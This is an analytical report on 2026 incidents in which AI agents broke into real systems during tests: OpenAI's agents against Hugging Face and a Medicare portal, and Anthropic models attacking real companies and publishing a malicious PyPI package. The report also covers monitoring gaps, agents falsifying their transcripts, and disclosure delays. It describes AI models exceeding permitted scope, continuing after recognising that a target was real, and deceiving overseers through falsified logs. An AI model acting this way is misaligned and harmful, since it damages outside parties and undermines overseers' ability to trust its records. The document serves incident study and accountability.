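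On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already cancelled two while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. It is also rather worrying, because the alert that led OpenAI to the answer concerned a different attack and would never have come if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

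Hugging Face might then have traced the server name to OpenAI by itself. A firm like Dogwood, without automated detection or specialists to examine the logs, might never have found out.

OpenAI had software that scans agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work but not these evaluations. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors while investigating this case, so the estimate may overstate how well they would have worked. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

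OpenAI also took time to stop the models completely. By 23 July it had reports that all runs of the research model's family had ended, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### The records that made a reconstruction possible

The agents attacked with their safeguards reduced, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, mostly from logs they left on a code sandbox. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because a record of an attack looks much like an attack. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. It advises other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

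OpenAI had more detailed records, including a copy of the message board's 1.2 million entries and transcripts that showed each agent's reasoning next to its actions. By matching the two, investigators could see which agent had posted a message and why. Ezell and colleagues had argued in 2025 that reports of agent incidents needed this kind of evidence.

The records also have gaps. Rebuilding the package server on 6 July cleared the earlier message board. OpenAI kept the old server's storage, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Most of the later transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity. The agents gained administrator rights on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, so they may also have been able to change what was copied. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

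Some agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, so that the recorded result of a command differed from the real one. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain at least one such falsification, all of them small and fairly obvious tests. But OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent changed a log after it was written, in which case both accounts could be true. On a plainer reading they conflict, which matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to supervise agents.

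### What each publication revealed

OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on 20 July, the day it discovered the connection, and announced it publicly on 21 July. It said it was releasing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" and to show what models could now do, and would publish more once the investigation was complete. These seem good reasons to publish early. Naming the operator put Hugging Face at little extra risk because it had already disclosed the intrusion and closed the weakness.

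The rest came out in stages over five weeks.

| Publication | What it revealed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An AI agent system had broken in and taken credentials and some internal data | The operator, then unknown, and whether the intruder had reached customers' data |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Its own models were responsible, during a test with reduced safeguards | The warning signs since May, the number of agents and the other services involved |
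| Hugging Face, late July | A detailed sequence of the agents' actions, with code | A confirmed motive, which it could only infer |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The earlier warnings, a dated list of events and the attack on its own systems | The prompt, the name of one affected service and a full account of its staff's decisions |
| METR and Redwood, 26 August | The number of agents, how they cooperated and how they reasoned | The exact number launched, their budgets and most of their reasoning word for word |

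*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the missing prompt as an important gap. The METR and Redwood report partly fills it, since the investigators confirmed that the instructions restricted each agent to one intended flaw. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code. There is a case for leaving out working attack code, but withholding the prompt's wording from other laboratories is harder to justify.

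OpenAI's July statement was accurate in places but easy to misread. Its security team had noticed later activity on OpenAI's own network, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. But OpenAI wrote that the team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" straight after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack. OpenAI also called the test environment "highly isolated" in the statement, although agents had been getting out of it since May.

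OpenAI's disclosure therefore looks fast or slow depending on which event it is measured from. The company went public one day after it linked its agents to the breach, and ten days after they first extracted information from a Hugging Face server. But its staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and OpenAI took three months to acknowledge this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those missed signals. A warning in June would have helped Hugging Face far more than a quick announcement in July.

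Hugging Face's response was friendly. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for collaborating, though he added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His remarks appeared in OpenAI's announcement, where he was unlikely to complain, and OpenAI had just given his company special access to its models for cyber defence.

Other affected parties had less control over when and how the public found out. On 28 July OpenAI said that the agents had used leaked credentials for four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying service owners. Modal said the agents had compromised a customer's system running on its platform, but not the platform itself. OpenAI's report refers to another service as "Organization 1". Withholding the name may well protect that company, but its users can't tell from the report whether to check their accounts.

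JFrog published fixes for its software before OpenAI had fully explained how the agents had used it. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight flaws that JFrog's release notes credited to OpenAI. Other companies could repair their package servers by late July, and how to do so was probably the most urgent thing for them to learn.

### How METR and Redwood got access

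OpenAI chose its investigators, hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its technical findings and inviting METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with the company on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days.

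The team received about 1,300 transcripts, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request further data. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main research model. METR took no payment, as per its usual policy, but the team used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

The agreement limited the team to seven questions, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The questions didn't cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it.

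OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the team's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the team paraphrased the rest. It also withheld some figures and details of the main model's training as commercial secrets. The team stated that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is useful, but readers cannot verify it.

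Many transcripts were millions of words long, so the team had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes, some of which the researchers missed for a while, and tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

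They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem, because an airline can't choose whether NTSB investigators come or what they may publish.

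According to The Decoder, METR had described a more ambitious kind of inquiry, which could take weeks or months. It would trace an agent's misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR also saw value in narrower investigations that establish basic facts sooner. By that standard the six days were useful, because they corrected the public account of the agents' motive and uncovered the falsified transcripts. But the team's questions did not cover the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, even though it fell within the dates under investigation.

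## Other test breaches of 2026 and how long disclosure took

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its old test runs for similar incidents. OpenAI also reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs. Both companies found that their models had entered outsiders' systems weeks or months before, without anyone noticing at the time. Google, Meta and UK AISI also had cases. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within three days of finding out, while OpenAI took about four weeks to email an Australian government agency.

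### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but at this scale of testing even very rare failures will happen several times.

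In all six runs, the model had a capture-the-flag task in a test environment from Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same cause but relies on Anthropic's account.

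The gap seems to have been in the arrangement between the developer and the evaluator. Anthropic writes that either side could have caught it by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It doesn't explain what the misunderstanding was. Each firm may have thought the other had closed the connection, which a clearer contract could prevent. Or Irregular may have thought Anthropic wanted it open, in which case the test network needs a written specification. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is decent, but other developers still can't tell from its account which mistake to look for.

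The most serious incident began much like the hypothetical breach at Dogwood. Irregular had given its fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address. Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of the runs, it then reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

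Another model, Mythos 5, found setup instructions for new employees in its fictional environment. The instructions named a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name so that the fictional company's machines would install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and then found a free email provider that worked.

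The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

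It is harder to work out whom to notify in this incident because nobody had chosen the security company as a target, and the model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. Anthropic counts one affected organisation and says it also told PyPI. The post doesn't identify the owners of the other 14 systems or mention whether anyone contacted them. Those systems may all have been automated scanners that suffered no harm, but their owners could judge that better.

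The third incident involved an internal research model. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection (entering database commands into an ordinary input field). It ended the attack after concluding in its reasoning that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

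Only this newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic sees as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. The company rightly adds that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this. Each model had a different task and saw different evidence that its target was real. Even the newest model had scanned thousands of outside addresses before it stopped.

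Anthropic had removed the filters and misuse monitoring it uses on its public models but left the models' safety training in place. That training was evidently not enough to keep the models from going beyond the agreed target. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks, which is plausible because the techniques were basic and well known.

Anthropic also regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because its models went out through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to escape. This is fair for most of what happened, because Anthropic's models had false information about where they were. It is less convincing for the four Opus 4.7 runs, which continued after the model had identified that information as false.

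### Google, Meta, UK AISI and the Philadelphia police

Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Google and Meta reached outside systems. Both companies had disclosed their incidents by 24 September, when *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) mentioned them alongside Anthropic's. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cyber test in May. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, so the site's date for Google deserves some caution too.

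It is unclear who left the gap in either case. Irregular's involvement doesn't prove that it did, because a developer can ask for internet access or specify the test network badly. But an evaluator that works for several developers can notice a pattern that they can't, since each sees only its own transcripts. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. An evaluator in that position should warn its other customers the same day, without waiting for anyone to publish.

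In UK AISI's case the evaluator was a government body. Its 122 runs included 19 unsanctioned actions, and Nolan's report on the White House framework described actions in July against real people and organisations. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because Anthropic counted runs that ended in a break-in, while UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions, which need not be break-ins and several of which could come from one run. It is also unclear whether the institute, the developer or their agreement left the gap.

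An Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The incident belongs with the other test breaches because the model acted on people outside the test. Sending a tip doesn't require breaking into anything, so an alarm that looks for guessed passwords or stolen keys might not go off. Telling the affected party is also more urgent than after most data thefts, because officers may act on a tip within hours. If the tip names somebody, that person needs a correction as much as the police do. As with the Google and Meta cases, it is unclear whose mistake let the model reach an outsider.

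### OpenAI's model in the Medicare portal

The Australian case began with a research task that did not call for hacking. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement.

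The model had difficulty finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, recounts that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to a portal where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server.

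OpenAI was solely responsible because it ran the training and evaluation itself, without an outside evaluator. The model had live internet access because its task was to look things up. OpenAI has since blocked such access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages instead. If stored pages are good enough for the training, live access probably wasn't essential in June either.

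OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model sent requests through a public mapping tool, which supplies the necessary credentials to any browser. The system returned configuration details and logs as well as website data.
- At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results.
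- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. Separate attempts to get past the access controls failed.

These cases would be hard to classify under any reporting rule. The intrusion into the Medicare portal is clearly a test breach. The failed attempts at the Institute are closer to a near miss, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material its agents should have been able to see. A company that reported only clear break-ins would have contacted one of the four bodies, while a company that reported every unintended action would probably have contacted all four.

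People also disagreed about how serious the Medicare breach was. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent had found a way round blocks meant to stop it. In Jose and Thomas, Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says it appears to be a significant escalation from earlier incidents. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate figures on healthcare use, with no medical histories or bank details, though the government still considered the breach serious.

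The data were fairly harmless, but Chiodo's concern seems justified. The model had been given a question about skin medicines, not told to attack something as it would be in a capture-the-flag exercise, so developers can't assume the risk is limited to cyber evaluations and absent from the rest of training.

### Four dates for each case

The table shows when the main events happened in 2026, with the Hugging Face breach for comparison. "Discovery" means discovery by the developer or evaluator. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

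| Case | Occurrence | Discovery | Affected party told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one still unreached on 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Google | May, on weak evidence | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September |
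| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September |
| UK AISI | July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first three cases have enough dates to measure the delays. Anthropic gives no exact day in April, so the figures for its delays are ranges, and they apply only to its earliest incidents.

| Case | Days from occurrence to notice | Days from discovery to notice | Days from occurrence to public disclosure | Days from discovery to public disclosure |
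|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Anthropic, earliest incidents | 88 to 117 | 3 | 91 to 120 | 6 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 83 | 29 | 97 | 43 |

The usual figure for the delay before the Medicare notice is 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gets this figure by counting from 18 June to 10 September, the dates Albanese gave. But 18 June is the American date of the break-in, which happened early on 19 June in Australia, and the September date is Australian. Using Australian dates for both, the delay is 83 days.

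The choice of starting event matters far more than that one day. Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to tell the people it had affected if the count starts when the breach occurred. If it starts at discovery, Anthropic took three days and OpenAI took 29. The first measure mostly reflects how long a breach went unnoticed, and the second mostly reflects how long the company waited once it knew.

Neither count is entirely fair to the people affected. Services Australia was exposed for 83 days, regardless of what OpenAI knew. The count from discovery also depends on what a company treats as discovery. In the Hugging Face case, treating the late May warnings as discovery would move the date to well before 20 July. In the Medicare case, the security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so somebody may have noticed it a little earlier.

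Under the 72-hour rule from the Dogwood example, counted from discovery, Anthropic's notice on the third day would have been close to the limit. OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by about 15 August. If the 72 hours had been counted from the break-in, the deadline would have been 22 June.

### Why the notices came late

OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age, so it isn't surprising that it took until August to find an intrusion from June. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it meant to finish investigating first and then explain everything to them in detail, but concedes that it should have told them earlier what it had found so far.

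The email that OpenAI finally sent, after four weeks, was only five paragraphs long and got an important detail wrong. In it, OpenAI reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". By 28 September, in a statement relayed by IT-Online, the company was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left stolen credentials in use for another 18 days. Waiting for a complete account can be reasonable, because a vague warning may send an agency's staff looking in the wrong place, and a company that corrects itself three times may lose their trust. But since waiting didn't make this email accurate, OpenAI might as well have sent a rough notice in August and corrected it later.

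OpenAI also sent the notice to a poor address, an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the email called the matter a "security vulnerability". This is the usual way to report a software flaw, but it is less suitable when the sender's own model has already used the flaw. Staff sorting tips could easily miss the difference.

The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. Its security staff began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, when the agency also notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence agency. The prime minister's office and several other bodies were told nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but Services Australia didn't ask the company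 for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

Nearly two weeks of the delay before public disclosure came after OpenAI had given notice. The government had some reason to be careful, because it needed to confirm the flaw and repair the portal before drawing attention to it. In the tabled messages, officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Besides complaining about OpenAI, Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, which was a fair question.

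A direct call to a senior official would probably have saved several days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an opportunity to disclose the breach when he met Marles earlier in September, but Marles said that Altman hadn't mentioned it.

Anthropic has not explained why it took three days to notify the organisations, but it discovered the intrusions on Friday 24 July and wrote to the organisations on the Monday. That delay is short compared with four weeks, but long if somebody else could be using the same weak password, and Anthropic's agents had needed only basic techniques to get in. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had detected the intrusion, so they could hardly have started protecting themselves before Anthropic told them.

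Anthropic published on 30 July while it was still trying to reach the third organisation. That seems acceptable because the post named none of the three, and other laboratories could immediately check their own test networks for open connections. Anthropic withheld most transcripts to protect the organisations, but promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week. It was also discussing a third-party review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

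OpenAI apologised to Australia in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October when he opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

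Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). With this, the company rightly abandoned its earlier reason for waiting. He also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", perhaps to reassure. But many other people could have carried out a simple attack on a government server, which makes a month of silence about the weakness harder to defend.

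### Manifold Security's count of 59 incidents

Manifold Security, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, has tried to measure how well companies disclose such incidents. As of 30 October, its ledger contained 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action in an incident to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's earliest incidents took longer than the median to disclose, and the Hugging Face breach took far less time.

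Manifold includes publicly reported incidents in which an agent did something harmful that its operator didn't intend, from sandbox escapes to attacks through software that other systems depend on. The ledger isn't limited to tests, so the median isn't a measure of the usual delay for a test breach. The count also starts at the agent's first action, so the 70 days include both the time before anyone noticed and the time a company spent deciding what to say.

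The ledger also scores what companies disclosed. They fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 per cent of the 59 incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12 per cent (about 7). Manifold found that companies did not fully disclose 92 per cent of what it calls "core details" about an agent's setup, such as its instructions and reasoning settings. Bastien Eymery, a Manifold vice-president, said most disclosures contained some information but left a lot out.

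These percentages count only full disclosure, and IT Brew doesn't explain what Manifold counts as full. Anthropic's July post names two of its three models and calls the third an internal research model. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding but doesn't explain it. Under a strict definition, the post could be marked incomplete on both counts, the same result as for a company that published two sentences. Another tester would probably find the missing detail about the network more useful than the name of an unreleased model.

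Manifold also has a commercial interest in the result. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes one of its products, which maps an agent's components and their connections to outside tools. Customers have more reason to buy such a product if they believe AI companies tell them too little. The ledger's dates are fairly easy to check against public statements, so this interest is less likely to have biased the 70-day median than the judgements about what counts as full disclosure.

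Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking firm Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He accepted that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long a company needs to fix the weakness. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws, as a rough model for what to disclose.

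The comparison works well for the flaw in JFrog's package server, because other owners of the software need to know which version to replace. It works less well for Anthropic's case, because the causes included a misunderstanding between two firms and weak passwords at a third, and a catalogue of software flaws has no obvious place for either. Nelson also thought companies might often need to tell the users of affected software before telling the public, and acknowledged that such a broad subject would be hard to standardise.

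A larger problem with the median is that the ledger can't include undisclosed incidents. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without Anthropic's own review they might never have been listed. Recent incidents are also more likely to appear if the company disclosed them quickly. A breach from early September could be in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed within about two months. Both effects probably make disclosure look faster or more common than it is.

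The searches that companies began in July raise the median delay instead, because they uncover old incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If that review uncovered a breach from December 2025 and OpenAI announced it the next day, its delay in the ledger would still be most of a year.

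## What the companies promised afterwards, and the plan for a joint standards body

In August 2026, while OpenAI was still reviewing its old test runs, the non-profit GuideLight AI Standards graded five developers on how well they had prepared for losing control of a model. None got more than half marks. Over the next few months, developers announced pauses, outside evaluators and audits, and three of them worked on plans for an industry body that would write common rules. Most of these promises are about preventing a breach, and few would help a firm like Dogwood find out about one.

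### GuideLight's grades

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser on policy and ethics, founded GuideLight, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*. The organisation read what Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published about their safety measures and scored each company from zero to five on six practices. These include keeping logs of what models do inside the company, monitoring that activity, stopping a system after repeated violations, and giving independent reviewers access.

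Another of the six is having a containment plan, an emergency plan for when the sandbox has failed or is about to. According to the business site Inc. Russia, GuideLight means a protocol, written in advance, for when a company detects a model trying to get round human control. It should set out which access rights the company will revoke, who may go on working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut the system down completely.

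The table shows GuideLight's results alongside the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index, which the non-profit published in July, covers a much wider range of safety work.

| Company | GuideLight score (0 to 5) | GuideLight grade | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | C+ | C |
| Google | 1.50 | D+ | C |
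| xAI | 0.83 | D- | F |
| Meta | 0.67 | F | D+ |

Anthropic and OpenAI tied overall, although OpenAI scored 3 for its containment plan and Anthropic scored 0. If the overall scores are simple averages, which would fit the figures, each company earned 15 of 30 possible points, and Anthropic must have outscored OpenAI 15 to 12 on the other five practices. La Nación could therefore report that Anthropic shared the best result, while Inc. Russia put it among the worst.

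The containment plan should probably count for more than one sixth of the score for test breaches. A written rule on when to stop might have changed OpenAI's 27 June decision to let the ExploitGym run continue. According to GuideLight, Anthropic's August risk report doesn't mention restricting a model's deployment, which is one of the simpler measures such a plan could include.

Google lost points because it had not yet put its latest safety plans into practice, though GuideLight gave it some credit for having them. xAI and Meta had few concrete plans. The two sets of graders ranked them in opposite order, so the ranking at the bottom seems to depend a good deal on what a grader looks for.

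A Google spokesperson replied that the assessment didn't reflect all of the company's safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta also declined to say whether it had one, and pointed to its existing system for assessing risks. OpenAI said it had a procedure for restricting access, pausing work and shutting a model down, and had already used it.

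Google's objection is fair, because GuideLight graded what companies published, not what they did. A company could score zero despite having an excellent private plan, or score well by publishing a good plan and ignoring it. OpenAI had the better containment score but was slow to shut its agents down in July. Still, outsiders can't rely on a plan they don't know exists, and Google and Meta could have confirmed that they had one without revealing its contents.

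Adler told reporters he was surprised by how little the companies disclose about what they would do in a serious incident. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, explained in Inc. Russia that a company may be sued for false advertising if it breaks a very specific public promise. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague plans or keep precise ones private, and they have the same reason to be vague in the promises they have made since.

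### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic described its changes on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and an environment is the simulated setting for those tasks. It was sensible to pause some training too, since an agent can reach outside systems during either training or evaluation.

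OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned such run until 28 August. It paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

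Both companies probably lost a good deal of time and money to these pauses, so they are more than gestures. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when it was safe to start again, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions. OpenAI's second pause came within a month of the first one ending, which suggests that the company had resumed too early or fixed the wrong things.

A company can pause without disclosing a breach that has already happened. OpenAI came closest to promising disclosure when Kwon spoke to the Australian inquiry about informing people early, but he was describing a lesson and gave no deadline.

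On 28 September OpenAI proposed using safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To write one for its own test, Birch would have to claim that the agents can't reach outside machines, and support the claim with the results of an attempt to send traffic out through the mirror. That attempt might have exposed the configuration error.

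But a safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer that writes and approves its own safety case could easily make the same mistake. Because a safety case is meant to show that a breach won't happen, it also isn't a natural place to promise to report one.

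#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further towards outside checking in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies embed evaluators from other organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals decided. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other two proposals, industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries, can't start until others agree.

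The METR and Redwood researchers investigated only after the attack, during a short stay with an agreed list of questions. An evaluator already embedded there in June might have seen the first alert and asked why the run was still going.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping inspectors at nuclear plants full time. But those inspectors work for the regulator, and a plant can't send them away because it dislikes their findings, whereas an embedded evaluator is there at the company's invitation. The arrangement's value depends largely on who pays, whether the evaluator can see training runs as well as finished models, and whether it may publish without the company's approval.

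Whether embedding helps with disclosure also depends on the contract. An evaluator who has to keep everything confidential can't tell Dogwood about the breach. A better contract would let the evaluator contact the owner of an affected system directly if the developer hadn't done so within, say, three days.

By November some people at both companies wanted more than better supervision. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" across the industry, which developers would exceed only if they understood how their models behave. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a partisan site's summary of reporting by Axios, describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic arguing over whether to keep new models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal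 doesn't make it safe". That is true of test breaches, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

It is too early to know how long these promises will last. Companies can usually withdraw voluntary promises easily, and the Future of Life Institute had concluded in July that even the industry's leaders on safety were retreating from earlier commitments.

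### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint document with President Trump. Most people call it the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

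The government and the companies then took two months to agree on dates. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its chairs met the signatories and set deadlines for four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls these the central goals of a "nonbinding accord". The White House listed SpaceX as attending that meeting, but the September accounts name xAI.

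The Accord has four layers, from the company's own monitoring up to its board. The dates below come from the White House statement as Reuters reported it.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce how they will introduce technical controls on their models | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
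| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The technical controls are the most relevant part. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is close to a definition of a test breach. However, the December deadline applies only to a plan. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the statement more fully. The companies agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for controls covering both cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company could meet that deadline by announcing that it will have working controls in 2028.

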